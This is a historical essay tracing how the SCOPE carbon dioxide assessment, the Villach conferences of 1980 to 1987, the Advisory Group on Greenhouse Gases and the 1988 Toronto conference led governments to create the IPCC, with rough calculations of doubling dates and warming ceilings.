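WMO, UNEP and ICSU initiated SCOPE's other assessment, which they wanted to use. After their meeting at Villach in 1980, they agreed on a fuller assessment of carbon dioxide, due in 1985, and an accompanying conference. UNEP was the main funder, and the International Meteorological Institute in Stockholm began the work in 1982.

Bert Bolin directed the institute. In 1959, before measurements had clearly shown any rise in carbon dioxide, he and a colleague estimated how much the air would contain by 2000, and their estimate was close. He also edited SCOPE's 1979 book on the carbon cycle. Bo Döös, a former doctoral student of Bolin's, had run the institute for a time in the 1960s. Bolin and Döös edited the new assessment with Jill Jäger and Richard Warrick, who worked on the effects of climate on society. The organizers of the nuclear study had to assemble a group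 from scratch and wait for Moscow to agree, but the carbon dioxide assessment could build on an existing institute and two earlier SCOPE books on the carbon cycle.

*The Greenhouse effect, climatic change, and ecosystems* (Bolin, 1986) has more than 540 pages and, like the nuclear study, moves from causes to effects. After an opening synthesis, William Keepin and two co-authors ask how much carbon dioxide future energy use will release. Bolin asks how much of it will stay in the air, and a third chapter adds the other greenhouse gases and aerosols. Robert Dickinson then covers the climate models. Tom Wigley and two colleagues discuss what past warm periods suggest about a warmer world, and how scientists could detect man-made warming in the record. Later chapters cover sea level, farming and forests. Bolin wrote or co-wrote three of the chapters, so here too a leading researcher was assessing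 work that was partly his own.

The synthesis compared its findings with those of earlier assessments so readers could see what had changed. Carbon dioxide looked likely to build up somewhat more slowly than the 1980 Villach meeting and a 1983 American academy study had suggested. The synthesis also took into account an important paper on the other greenhouse gases that appeared late in the work. The broadest review came at the Villach conference in October 1985, where scientists from other fields and from government agencies went over the findings. Franz reports that they spent a day on the science, with very little dissent by the chairman's recollection. That was a short time for so large a subject, but they did not simply endorse the findings. According to Franz, they lowered the top of the assessment's ranges for warming and sea level. They also declined to attribute the warming observed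 so far to greenhouse gases as firmly as SCOPE had.

The International Science Council calls the book the first comprehensive international assessment of how greenhouse gases would affect the environment. It reached its main audience at the conference, before it was published. Nilsson's *Greenhouse Earth* (1992), a popular account that draws on the book, came out six years later. For nuclear winter, by contrast, SCOPE had commissioned a plain-language book as part of the original project.

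### Why only one led to a permanent body

The quality of the science probably isn't the explanation. Both groups acknowledged that their studies linked several uncertain models in sequence. The nuclear estimates did come down after publication, which may have cost them some credibility. But the carbon dioxide assessment had, if anything, widened the range for future warming, and governments still went ahead. The people involved also overlapped. Thomas Malone, an American meteorologist who represented ICSU on Warner's committee, attended Villach in 1985 and spoke there in favour of a climate treaty.

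Warner's committee on nuclear winter also wrote that it would be appropriate for an international group of scientists to reappraise the findings periodically and report to governments and citizen groups. This role is fairly close to that of the IPCC.

One difference was that carbon dioxide was accumulating. Each year brought new measurements, so governments had a reason to want a fresh assessment every few years. A nuclear winter would happen once or never, and Warner's committee accepted that many of its effects would stay in doubt unless there was a war. New models could still change the findings, as they did in 2007, but a standing panel would have had little to report in most years. Governments had already shown that they were willing to have a permanent scientific body on a nuclear subject when there was something to monitor. In 1955 the UN General Assembly created a scientific committee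 on the effects of atomic radiation, which still exists. Fallout from weapons tests was then landing on people every year, and scientists could measure it.

Military secrecy and rivalry probably mattered as well. An assessment of nuclear winter depends on how many warheads would fall on cities, and no nuclear power wanted an international committee examining its targeting. The votes of Britain, France and Russia in 2024 suggest that they remained reluctant after the Cold War. The weather service directors who could explain carbon dioxide to their ministers had no standing on nuclear strategy.

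Addressing the two hazards also required different numbers of governments. The United States and the Soviet Union owned most of the weapons and already negotiated with each other about them. According to Harwell, India might lose more people than either country, but it had no seat in those talks. Nearly every country burned fuel or cleared forest, so any agreement on greenhouse gases would need many governments, and they would need a shared account of the science as a basis for bargaining. This difference is a better explanation for why a climate body would be intergovernmental than for why one appeared so soon.

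The sponsors seem the best explanation for the timing. Academies and private foundations paid for most of the nuclear study, and its final request did not specify who should carry it out. The General Assembly took up the subject, so there was a route to governments, but no agency with staff and a budget had made nuclear winter part of its programme. Two intergovernmental organisations had commissioned the carbon dioxide assessment with ICSU, helped pay for it and arranged a conference to discuss it. When the scientists at Villach asked for regular assessments, they could address the request to the organisations that had invited them.

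## The Villach conference of 1985

Twice before 1985, WMO, UNEP and ICSU had brought scientists to Villach, Austria, to discuss carbon dioxide, and both times the scientists asked for more research. In October 1985, the scientists at Villach estimated about as much warming as before, but this time they told governments to start taking it into account.

### The meetings of 1980 and 1983

The sponsors wanted the 1980 meeting to guide their own work and their advice to nations. The International Science Council dates the meeting to October, but WMO's *On the assessment of the role of CO² on climate variations* (1981) has November in its title. Experts reviewed the sources of carbon dioxide, the carbon cycle, the likely change in climate, and the effects on ice, ecosystems and economies. According to Franz, they judged serious effects probable enough to justify an international commitment to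 research, but thought it premature to plan how to manage carbon dioxide.

Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer who was there, remembers the meeting as the moment when "the scientists convinced themselves that this was serious", but the results did not circulate widely. Bolin, who chaired it, recalled talking on the train home about the need for a broader, deeper and more international analysis, which led to the SCOPE assessment.

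The September 1983 meeting had a narrower purpose. Biologists needed to know which changes the climate models could predict, and modellers needed to know which changes mattered to living things. Four scientists, including Bolin and Wigley, gave an update on the climate itself. They had revised the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide downwards, so they now put the rise since then at 22 to 31 per cent. They still expected about 440 parts per million by 2025, plus or minus 10. (The actual figure was about 425, according to *Forty years ago today (Oct 15, 1985) a clear loud climate warning* (2025), on the history blog All Our Yesterdays.) Models still gave a warming of 1.5 to 4°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, though the scientists now thought the true range might be wider because the models left out some feedbacks. They recommended only further work on impacts.

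### The people at the 1985 meeting

James Bruce, a senior official of Canada's weather service, chaired the conference, which ran from 9 to 15 October. The International Science Council's history names Bolin as chairman, but WMO's *Report of the International Conference on the Assessment of the Role of Carbon Dioxide* (1986) names Bruce, and Franz interviewed Bruce about the conference.

Franz counts 89 participants, from 29 countries and the three sponsoring organisations. John Maunder, the only New Zealander, remembers a hundred experts from 30 countries (Maunder (2019), in *Climate Change 2019 and Villach 1985*). Some came from developing countries, but Agrawala notes that most came from developed ones. The sponsors chose the participants. ICSU mostly picked academics, while WMO and UNEP tended to pick scientists who worked for governments or under contract to them.

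All the participants attended as individuals, and the organisers asked them to "shed their national policy perspectives". That was probably easier for the academics. Officials from the US Department of Energy thought the uncertainties were still too great and wanted a weaker statement, although participants disagree about how openly the officials argued for it at Villach.

The group also included biologists, engineers and other specialists who had not followed climate science closely. Many of them worked in government bureaus and were used to asking what a finding meant in practice. William Clark, an environmental policy researcher, gave a keynote paper on that question, *On the Practical Implications of the Carbon Dioxide Question*. According to its abstract, greenhouse gases would certainly go on rising for several decades, but the timing and size of the warming and the best strategy for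 dealing with it were uncertain.

### Adding up the other gases

Bruce told Franz that the other greenhouse gases were "the biggest buzz of the conference". Methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and the chlorofluorocarbons are much scarcer than carbon dioxide, but each molecule absorbs far more infrared, partly at wavelengths that carbon dioxide and water vapour let through. In 1985 Veerabhadran Ramanathan and colleagues published strong evidence that these gases together could matter as much as carbon dioxide.

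The SCOPE report put the warming from the other gases at about half of the warming from carbon dioxide, while the conference participants wrote that the other gases were already almost as important as carbon dioxide. The two estimates may measure different things. Carbon dioxide had been building up since the nineteenth century and chlorofluorocarbons for only a few decades, so the other gases could account for a third of the total warming so far and nearly half of what people were adding each year.

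A rough calculation shows how this changes the date of an effective doubling. The warming effect of carbon dioxide grows with the logarithm of its concentration, so every doubling has the same effect. With a pre-industrial level of 275 parts per million, which fits the estimates from the 1983 meeting, a concentration of C produces log₂(C/275) of the effect of a doubling. The calculation assumes that the concentration grows at a steady rate from 343 parts per million in 1984 to the 440 that scientists expected for 2025, or about 0.6 per cent a year, and at the same rate afterwards. It also assumes that the other gases always add half of carbon dioxide's warming effect.

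| Year | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Share of a doubling's effect, carbon dioxide alone | Share with the other gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 343 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 2025 | 440 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 2062 | 550 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

On these assumptions the world reaches the equivalent of a doubling in about 2025, some 37 years sooner than with carbon dioxide alone. The scientists at Villach said it could happen as early as 2030. If the other gases had matched carbon dioxide all along, the date would have been about 2005, so the conference's date fits the SCOPE report's "half" better than the conference's own "almost as important". The other gases bring the date forward by more if carbon dioxide grows more slowly, as in SCOPE's middle scenario, where carbon dioxide alone would not double until near the end of the twenty-first century. In every case, the full warming would come later than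 the doubling.

None of this changed the expected size of the warming. The participants gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, the same range that a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had published in 1979. The SCOPE report had gone up to 5.5°C. The participants expected the sea to rise by 20 to 140 centimetres, compared with 20 to 165 in the SCOPE report.

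But the new date mattered a great deal to the participants. Jill Jäger, one of the SCOPE editors, remembered realising that large changes could come within 30 to 50 years, which made them a problem for people already alive. Much of this urgency came from the SCOPE assessment's work on the other gases, which was one of its weaker parts. The assessment said that scientists understood little about how these gases circulate, and that the data were inadequate for deciding how to limit them.

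### What the scientists asked for

The participants began their statement by writing that people were planning investments in dams, irrigation, coastal defences, farmland and energy supplies as if past climate records were a reliable guide to the future, and that this was "no longer a good assumption". Many observers credit Bruce with this passage. An official from the province of Alberta had asked him whether bailing out drought-stricken farms was "throwing good money after bad" if the region was going to stay dry. That question is much more useful to a government than whether the planet will be warmer in 2050, because the government has to decide about the farms this year.

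They tied climate to problems governments were already working on. Burning less coal and oil to reduce acid rain would also reduce greenhouse gases, and releasing fewer chlorofluorocarbons would both protect the ozone layer and slow warming. They thought some warming was now inevitable but that policies on energy and emissions could "profoundly" affect how much and how fast the climate warmed.

The participants recommended that:

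- governments should take the findings into account in their policies on development and on emissions
- scientists and policymakers should "begin active collaboration" to explore how well different policies would work
- governments and international bodies should give the public more information about greenhouse gases
- WMO, UNEP and ICSU should see that scientists reassess the subject periodically
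- the three sponsors should set up a small task force, which would, "if necessary", initiate consideration of a global convention.

The participants did not propose a limit on emissions or warming, and they left the task force to decide whether to raise the idea of a treaty. Their statement was cautious compared with later climate declarations, though it went well beyond the 1980 statement.

Maunder helped to write a finding that greenhouse gases were likely to be the most important cause of climate change over the next century. He and a few colleagues had some misgivings about the wording at the time, and were surprised at how quickly the idea caught on.

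### Why they went further than in 1980

WMO and UNEP later wrote, in the preface to the first IPCC assessments, that their joint work with ICSU "reached a decision stage" at Villach in 1985. The timing is harder to explain, because so much had stayed the same since 1980. The sponsors were the same, Tolba was already running UNEP, and Bolin was already at the centre of the scientific work.

Participants usually point to the greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. Bolin wrote that climate change "suddenly" became much more urgent. Tolba and Donald Smith, WMO's representative, stressed these other gases in their speeches at the conference, so the emphasis on them was not just hindsight. Smith mentioned nearly 290 man-made substances in the lower atmosphere that could add to the warming.

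Franz doubts that the science gave people much new reason for alarm. Papers had linked greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide to climate since 1975, and the US National Research Council's 1983 report argued at length that carbon dioxide should not remain the only concern. In Franz's view, people drew a different policy judgement from the science.

Her argument is convincing about the size of the warming and less so about the date. A result can be in print for ten years without affecting the people who build dams. At Villach, engineers and biologists heard it for the first time and saw climate scientists agree on it. Pier Vellinga, a Dutch coastal engineer who joined the work soon afterwards, realised that even the lowest predictions would transform his field.

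Thomas Malone's change of mind is the best evidence that the other gases were only part of the explanation. In 1984 he had urged "caution not panic" in testimony to the US Congress, in line with the 1983 report. At Villach he announced "a reversal of a position I held a year or so ago" and called for work to start on a convention. He described the warming from the other gases as a surprise, yet the 1983 report had included them. He also spoke of a growing sense that human activities could change the whole planet, and pointed to the recent agreement on ozone.

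The 1983 report was pessimistic about treaties. It said there were "few examples where a multinational environmental pact has succeeded", and listed the ozone layer among the problems on which even modest progress took decades. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. UNEP had brokered the convention and, according to Peter Usher, who represented UNEP in the talks, wanted to broker more. Most of the formal speakers at Villach connected climate to ozone or to other environmental problems.

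All Our Yesterdays gives more weight to the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, which in its view gave atmospheric scientists enough credibility and access to make a push on carbon dioxide worth trying. The treaty seems the likelier influence in October 1985, because the discovery had been public for only five months and Franz attributes the new optimism to the negotiations. Still, the treaty was a weak precedent, showing only that governments would sign an agreement about the atmosphere. The American Institute of Physics calls it a "toothless expression of hopes", and governments did not agree to cut chlorofluorocarbons until 1987.

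Franz also stresses that the participants did not have to speak for their governments. This helps to explain why they went further than national panels had. The 1983 American report, for example, concentrated on carbon dioxide. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on it, explained that Congress had authorised the study in a law about carbon-intensive fuels and that the Department of Energy was the agency mainly responsible for the research. The Villach participants were not answering a ministry's question, and no legislature would have to carry out their conclusions. But freedom from governments can't have been enough by itself, because an international meeting with the same sponsors had produced a cautious statement in 1980.

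The organisers had also said what they wanted. Tolba urged the participants to recommend an international committee on greenhouse gases and to encourage debate on the costs and benefits of "a radical shift away from fossil fuel consumption". James Dooge, speaking for ICSU, hoped that the conference would provide a foundation for national and international policy. Smith, the least ambitious of the three, asked mainly for a clear account of the science and guidance for research. According to Agrawala, UNEP had already called for a climate convention in a 1985 planning document. A sceptic could therefore say that Tolba invited scientists to Villach to recommend what he had already decided to do.

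That goes too far, because the participants softened the language on a treaty and reduced some of SCOPE's estimates. But the recommendations followed the sponsors' requests fairly closely, and the scientists probably would not have proposed a task force without prompting. The science writer Fred Pearce, quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *October 15, 1985* (2022), asked whether the cause was "atmospheric chemistry or personal chemistry".

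The earlier date, the ozone treaty and the wider range of specialists were all new since 1980. With only two meetings to compare, nobody can separate their effects properly, but the treaty probably did more to produce the call for a convention, since Malone and his American colleagues had known about the other gases in 1983 and still advised waiting. The earlier date probably did more to persuade the engineers and biologists.

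### How the conclusions spread

The participants had asked for more public information, but the conference's leaders made no effort to provide it, and the press took no notice of the meeting. Bruce said that WMO and UNEP used the report mainly as an internal document. The conclusions reached governments mostly through people who sat on more than one body.

Gordon Goodman, who directed the Beijer Institute in Stockholm, took part at Villach and advised the World Commission on Environment and Development on energy. The UN had created this commission in 1983 under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Its 1987 report relied almost entirely on Villach for its account of climate change, and several people told Franz that Goodman had drafted those passages. Franz found no sign that Bruce, Bolin or the other SCOPE editors had contacted the commission. The publisher reprinted the report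 six times in 1987, and when the commission presented it to the UN General Assembly that year, a representative of the Maldives helped draw attention to climate. Bruce also linked Villach to the Toronto conference of 1988, which his own agency organised.

Australia's council of environment ministers had discussed the greenhouse effect in 1981 and then dropped it. According to All Our Yesterdays, they took it up again in June 1986, when a government scientist gave them a presentation based on Villach. US Department of Energy officials came home from the conference and complained loudly that the group was not representative enough to dictate the terms of international action, which drew extra attention to the report. Agrawala suggests that rivalry played a part. The department was preparing its own climate assessment, competed with the Villach organisers for some of the same scientists, and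 had tried with little success to promote its work at the conference.

Villach's influence in West Germany is more doubtful. The German climatologist Egon Degens attended the conference and afterwards discussed climate with the German Physical Society. In November 1985 the society published a warning of a "climate catastrophe", and newspapers illustrated it with Cologne Cathedral in the North Sea. But the society had been studying the subject since the early 1980s and published within weeks of the conference, so it might well have issued the warning anyway.

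The British government showed little interest. Tom Wigley, who had co-written a chapter of the SCOPE book, told Pearce that Villach was a "waffly non-event" whose influence people had "grossly exaggerated". His view deserves some weight, because most of the enthusiastic recollections come from people who organised the meeting or whose later careers grew out of it. The Australian ministers' agenda and the Brundtland report are better evidence of influence because they don't depend on anyone's memories of the meeting.

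The other greenhouse gases had caused much excitement, but they largely dropped out of the discussion. Franz points out that no coalition of cattle ranchers or rice farmers formed to defend their methane emissions. Policymakers went back to arguing about carbon dioxide and fossil fuels, with warming now expected sooner.

Villach did not immediately lead to a climate convention. Agrawala thinks the scientific case was at least as strong as the one for ozone had been when governments signed the Vienna Convention. But a group of influential governments had wanted an ozone treaty before negotiations began, and no such group existed for climate in 1985. Within a year, the scientists did get the small task force they had asked for, which first met in Geneva in July 1986.

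## The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases and how it was displaced

WMO, UNEP and ICSU named their new task force the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG). Experts connected with it proposed limits on how fast the world should warm, and some of them helped write the best-known early call for cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. But the group had little money or authority, and governments had decided on a different kind of body within a year of the AGGG's first meeting. The AGGG last met in 1990.

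### Seven members and no budget

F. Kenneth Hare, a Canadian climatologist, chaired the first meeting, at WMO's headquarters on 1 and 2 July 1986. Agrawala writes that each of the three sponsors nominated two experts, and names six: Hare, Bolin, Gordon Goodman of the Beijer Institute, the Soviet physicist Georgy Golitsyn, the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe and the Egyptian ecologist Mohamed Kassas. In *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU*, Thomas Potter, who directed WMO's climate programme department, listed a seventh member, former SCOPE president Gilbert White. Potter was writing at the time, so the group probably started with seven members, though that doesn't fit two nominees from each sponsor.

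The main tasks Potter gave the group were to review international and regional studies every two years and to assess from time to time how fast greenhouse gases were increasing and with what effects. The members also wanted a way to get new findings to a wide audience. They suggested regional studies, for example of the Asian monsoon and the Great Lakes, and proposed reducing the problem by using energy more efficiently and replacing chlorofluorocarbons.

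Potter mentioned international agreements on chlorofluorocarbons but not the possible climate convention that the scientists at Villach had raised. Franz says the group was supposed to make recommendations on such a convention, while Agrawala says it had no specific mandate on which issues to cover. The sponsors may never have agreed on how far its advice should extend into policy.

The members had no formal duty to report to anyone, not even the governing bodies of WMO, UNEP and ICSU. So the directors of the weather services, who had been WMO's best channel to governments, had no formal say in the group's priorities, and the group did not have to tell them what it found. One close observer compared the members to private consultants to the heads of the three organisations. Bolin told Agrawala he had been "very ambivalent" about the group because it had "no money and no muscle".

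### The workshops of 1987 and the 0.1°C ceiling

After the first meeting, Goodman proposed workshops on how governments might respond to climate change, and got funding for them from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation. He organised the workshops with Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and George Woodwell of the Woods Hole Research Center.

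It is debatable whether these were the AGGG's workshops. Franz and Agrawala place them under its auspices, and the International Science Council credits the group with organising them. But the official summary, *Developing policies for responding to climatic change* (Jäger 1988), places them under the auspices of the Beijer Institute in its subtitle. Besides Goodman, Franz names only two AGGG members among the planners, Bolin and Hare. Agrawala adds that many members were too busy to have much influence, and stresses that the resulting proposals did not come from the group with the official mandate.

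Fifty scientists and technical experts from eleven countries met at Villach from 28 September to 2 October 1987. They drew up three scenarios of future warming, which Jill Jäger later described in a paper printed in WMO's *The Changing Atmosphere* (1989). If emissions continued on their present trend and the climate was moderately sensitive, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade. With higher emissions and a more sensitive climate, the rate would be 0.8°C, and with curtailed emissions and a less sensitive climate, it would be 0.06°C. The experts thought there was a nine in ten chance that warming would fall between the highest and lowest scenarios.

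They expected world food production as a whole to cope with all but the fastest warming. They considered forests more vulnerable. At 0.8°C of warming per decade, mid-latitude forests would begin to die back between 2000 and 2050, while at 0.06°C per decade they would suffer no major effects before 2100.

The second workshop, at Bellagio in Italy from 9 to 13 November, dealt with policy. The planners and fourteen others attended, including officials from the American and Dutch environment agencies and the Swedish and German cabinet offices. They proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade.

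They limited the rate of change because much of the damage depends on speed. A forest can follow a shifting climate only as fast as its seeds spread and grow, and the 0.1°C figure came from scientists who had studied how fast particular tree species could migrate. For sea level, the participants could draw on the experience of countries such as the Netherlands. They then calculated the emissions cuts needed to stay within the limits. Holding warming in the middle latitudes to 0.2°C per decade would require cutting emissions of gases other than carbon dioxide by 50 to 66 per cent, which existing technology would allow. Holding it to 0.1°C could also require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66 per cent.

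The last step depends heavily on how sensitive the climate is. If carbon dioxide grows by 0.6 per cent a year and the other gases add half as much warming effect again, as in the earlier calculation of the date of an effective doubling, each decade adds about 0.13 of the effect of a doubling. The table shows the eventual warming from that increase, ignoring the delay caused by the oceans, for the range of sensitivities that the scientists at Villach accepted in 1985.

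| Warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide | Eventual warming from one decade's increase | Share of that increase that would fit under 0.1°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.19°C | about a half |
| 3°C | 0.39°C | about a quarter |
| 4.5°C | 0.58°C | about a sixth |

A government that accepted the ceiling would therefore still not have known whether to cut the growth in the greenhouse effect by half or by five-sixths.

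Agrawala also doubts that there was a scientific basis, even ten years later, for one ceiling across all ecosystems and economies, though ecological thresholds may exist in particular places. He further argues that calling any rate of change "tolerable" or "dangerous" is a value judgement, which scientists were not qualified to make. Biologists can estimate how fast spruce or beech forests move, but whether a government should restrict coal to save them depends on how much people value the forests and what they would have to give up.

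The second objection is right about what kind of claim the ceiling was, but that isn't a reason to avoid ceilings. Any policy on emissions, including having none, accepts some rate of warming, and people can dispute a stated number. Several participants told Franz that they had deliberately shifted to targets to provide yardsticks for government action. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments themselves adopted a temperature limit, though on total warming rather than its rate. The weakness at Bellagio was that a few dozen people, chosen mainly by the organisers, made the judgement and presented it together with scientific findings. They could have set out the likely damage at several rates of warming and left the choice to governments. The Villach scenarios already did part of this.

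### The Toronto conference, June 1988

The AGGG received the workshop report in late 1987 and formed three working groups, but the proposals got much more attention at a conference in Toronto the following June. In May 1986, Canada's environment minister had offered to host the conference, and by February 1987 the planners had arranged for it to draw on the workshops' results.

According to WMO, 341 delegates came from 46 countries. Only 73 were physical scientists, while 118 were senior officials or policy and legal advisers, 50 came from industry or were energy specialists, and 50 were environmental activists. More than half, 204, were North American. The prime ministers of Canada and Norway spoke. A severe heat wave in the United States had made climate a news story, and so many reporters came that the organisers had to add press rooms.

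The conference statement appears in the United Nations' *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988). In it the participants compared the possible consequences of atmospheric change to those of nuclear war and asked governments to:

- cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005, as "an initial global goal"
- develop a framework convention to protect the atmosphere
- create a World Atmosphere Fund, financed partly by a levy on fossil fuel use in industrialised countries
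- support the IPCC, which WMO and UNEP were then setting up.

About half of the 20 per cent cut would come from energy efficiency and conservation, and the other half from changes in energy supply. The participants acknowledged that stabilising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would take cuts of more than 50 per cent, so they knew their target was only a first step.

Participants disagree about where the 20 per cent figure came from. Some told Franz that environmental groups had hijacked the conference and imposed it. Others credited the energy working group, whose members included the renewable energy supporter José Goldemberg and the nuclear advocate Wolf Häfele. This group calculated that efficiency could deliver a 10 per cent cut and new energy sources another 10. Others remembered a compromise between the roughly 60 per cent cut that the scientific assessment implied and the wish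 of some countries to do almost nothing. Franz suspects that both the energy group and the campaigners played a part. A separate working group on decision-making also called for a cut of 10 to 20 per cent by the turn of the century, which makes a hijacking less likely and suggests that figures of about this size were already circulating among the delegates.

Oppenheimer later wrote that the Bellagio report had provided a basis for the Toronto conference's recommendations. Franz sees no resemblance between the workshops' numbers and Toronto's, and concludes that science contributed very little to the 20 per cent target. But the workshops did spread the idea of giving governments a numerical target and a date. Goodman, Jäger and Oppenheimer also served on the committee that drafted the Toronto statement. Canada's ambassador sent the statement to the UN Secretary-General in September, for circulation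 to the General Assembly. The AGGG had no channel of its own to governments, so its ideas reached them through a member state.

### Why the group faded

The AGGG's third meeting, held in Toronto just after the conference, ended on 2 July 1988. Agrawala's *Early science-policy interactions in climate change* (1999) describes the conference as the beginning of the group's end. According to passages quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *July 2, 1988* (2026), many already marginal members then dropped out entirely, and by 1990 the group was "comatose". It met for the last time that year, during the Second World Climate Conference. The Stockholm Environment Institute, formerly the Beijer Institute, published four volumes from the group's work in 1990, but the IPCC's first report overshadowed them.

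In his 1997 paper, Agrawala blames the group's displacement on its sponsors' rushed design after Villach, which left it with too narrow an audience, no money and governments that did not feel involved. Another explanation is that governments pushed it aside because independent experts were starting to set targets. Franz writes that the group's creation and the 1987 workshops helped convince some governments that the work was moving too far outside their control. Peter Usher of UNEP told her that governments distrusted the group, thought it was not broadly based enough and wanted a forum with their own scientists. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, thinks the United States probably favoured an intergovernmental body partly to gain more control over the process.

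The dates rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, that the targets caused the decision. According to Agrawala, WMO's Executive Council asked for an intergovernmental mechanism in early June 1987. That was more than three months before the 1987 workshop at Villach, five months before anyone proposed a ceiling at Bellagio, and a year before the Toronto conference.

American officials' dissatisfaction with the AGGG also predated the targets. Agrawala counts it among the reasons for the 1987 decision, along with Tolba's pressure for a convention. At that point the officials could object to the group's members, to who had chosen them and to what the experts at Villach had recommended in 1985, but not to a limit on warming. So a more modest version of the second explanation still holds, in which governments wanted control before the experts had proposed any numbers.

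In 1987, UNEP's member states apparently expected the AGGG and the new intergovernmental mechanism to work side by side for a while. UNEP (1987) asked Tolba to report on possible responses to climate change, taking the AGGG's findings into account, and to report separately on the new mechanism.

Agrawala's later study supports parts of both explanations. In the quoted passages he describes an almost "utopian" early period, when a small network of experts, international organisations and environmental groups nearly monopolised the subject, without interference from government vetting or industrial lobbies. As the costs of acting on climate became clearer, the group gradually lost its core participants and its sponsors' interest. He describes no deliberate closure. The growing attention to costs explains why governments would no longer leave the subject to a few advisers, and the group could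 not keep their support because of its design. The workshops may have mattered more at this stage, by making governments less inclined to rescue the group.

Lack of money can't have been the AGGG's deepest problem, because it would have been cheap to fix. The IPCC's Bureau, a small committee of member countries that co-ordinates the panel's work, first met in February 1989. There the United States confirmed a contribution of $50,000 to the panel's trust fund and pledged another $10,000 to help experts from developing countries attend (IPCC 1989). Sums of that size could have paid for meetings of seven advisers. Governments could not have gained ownership of the AGGG so easily. They would have had to appoint its members and approve its work, which would have made it a different kind of body.

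Bolin told the climate scientist Stephen Schneider in the mid-1980s that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own people had taken no part. Governments that wanted their own scientists involved were therefore not necessarily trying to suppress advice. Kassas was the AGGG's only member from a developing country. Fifteen countries attended the first IPCC Bureau meeting, including Brazil, China, Senegal and Zimbabwe, but Tolba still complained there that developing countries were not involved enough.

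Many of the people around the AGGG moved to the new panel. Bolin chaired the Bureau meeting, and Bruce and Usher attended for WMO and UNEP. Howard Ferguson, who had helped to plan the 1987 workshops and directed the Toronto conference, represented Canada. Pier Vellinga, the coastal engineer who had advised the workshops on sea-level rise, represented the Netherlands. Ferguson and Vellinga had been free to propose a ceiling on warming at Bellagio, but now they were there on behalf of governments.

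## How governments decided to create the IPCC, 1986 to 1988

The IPCC started as a compromise among American officials. Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, wanted a climate treaty and asked the United States to act. Officials in Washington disagreed about a treaty but agreed that governments should assess the science first. WMO and UNEP took up the idea in mid-1987, and the panel first met in November 1988.

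### Tolba's letter

Tolba hoped to repeat what UNEP had done for ozone. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 obliged governments only to take "appropriate actions" and to co-operate on research. But in an accompanying American-drafted resolution, governments told UNEP to start talks on a binding protocol. The weak agreement led to a strong one in 1987, when governments agreed in Montreal to cut chlorofluorocarbons.

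After the Villach conference, Tolba began consulting WMO and ICSU about a climate convention. He also wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, urging the United States to take appropriate policy action. The American answer mattered most because, as Agrawala explains, the United States emitted the most greenhouse gases, gave the UN system the most money and had the most experience of assessing climate research.

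Shultz was a promising person to ask. The National Security Archive (2024), an American group that publishes declassified documents, credits him with an especially important role in the 1987 ozone negotiations, when President Reagan overruled opponents in the Cabinet and backed the treaty. But the decision about how to reply on climate went to a board with members from many agencies.

### The dispute in Washington

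The National Climate Program Policy Board, which oversaw the government's climate plans, debated the reply during 1986. Hecht and Tirpak, two American officials who took part, wrote in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995) that most of the agencies present opposed negotiating a convention. Senior officials thought the evidence for warming was too inconsistent and incomplete to justify policies that would probably be expensive. This was also the prevailing view in the White House.

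The Department of Energy also objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The participants had attended as individuals, so no government had agreed to what they wrote.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department, which had become allies over ozone, supported the idea of a convention. They suggested that governments might first prepare an international scientific assessment, since the existing ones conflicted. Two American reports from 1983, for example, differed in how urgent they made the problem seem. Hecht and Tirpak compare the National Academy of Sciences' report to a flashing yellow light and the EPA's, *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, to a flashing red one.

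Congress was also adding to the pressure to act. In June 1986 senators including Al Gore wrote to the president of the academy that they were "deeply disturbed" by published reports on carbon dioxide, and asked for a review of the science.

The board decided to propose an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science, which each agency could support without changing its mind about climate policy. The Department of Energy would get an assessment by official experts. Officials who opposed a treaty would gain time, because nobody could expect them to negotiate before the assessment was finished. The EPA and the State Department believed that scientific assessments of ozone had helped governments agree on that subject, so for them the proposal was a step towards a treaty.

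The officials also had to decide who should run the mechanism. WMO was the obvious choice for the physics but lacked expertise on policy responses and several other subjects, so they needed UNEP. But they were wary of Tolba, who had alienated some close American allies in Latin America during the ozone talks. They proposed that WMO and UNEP run the mechanism jointly, which would limit his control. Agrawala reports that people at WMO also wanted to stop Tolba from "capturing" climate as he had captured ozone.

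ICSU, the third sponsor of Villach, dropped out and lost its say in who ran the assessment and what it covered. Agrawala gives two reasons, and is more confident of the first. ICSU cared more about research than policy, and in 1986 it launched a large research programme of its own, the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme. The second reason is that ICSU was non-governmental, which made it an awkward host for an intergovernmental body. ICSU's scientists still took part. Bolin became the panel's chairman, and the plan for its first scientific report assigned a section on future observing systems to representatives of two ICSU-backed research programmes.

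### The resolutions of 1987

WMO's four-yearly Congress met in May 1987. Delegates discussed the Villach conclusions and heard an advance briefing on the Brundtland report. According to Zillman, many national delegations asked WMO for authoritative information about man-made climate change. The Congress accepted the Villach scientists' recommendation of periodic assessments but wanted governments to guide the assessments, instead of leaving them solely to scientists serving in a personal capacity.

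The Congress's formal resolution was vaguer. Delegates asked WMO's Executive Council to arrange "appropriate mechanisms" for further work on greenhouse gases. The council made an important change a week later, when it asked WMO's Secretary-General to work with Tolba to establish an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the size, timing and potential impact of climate change.

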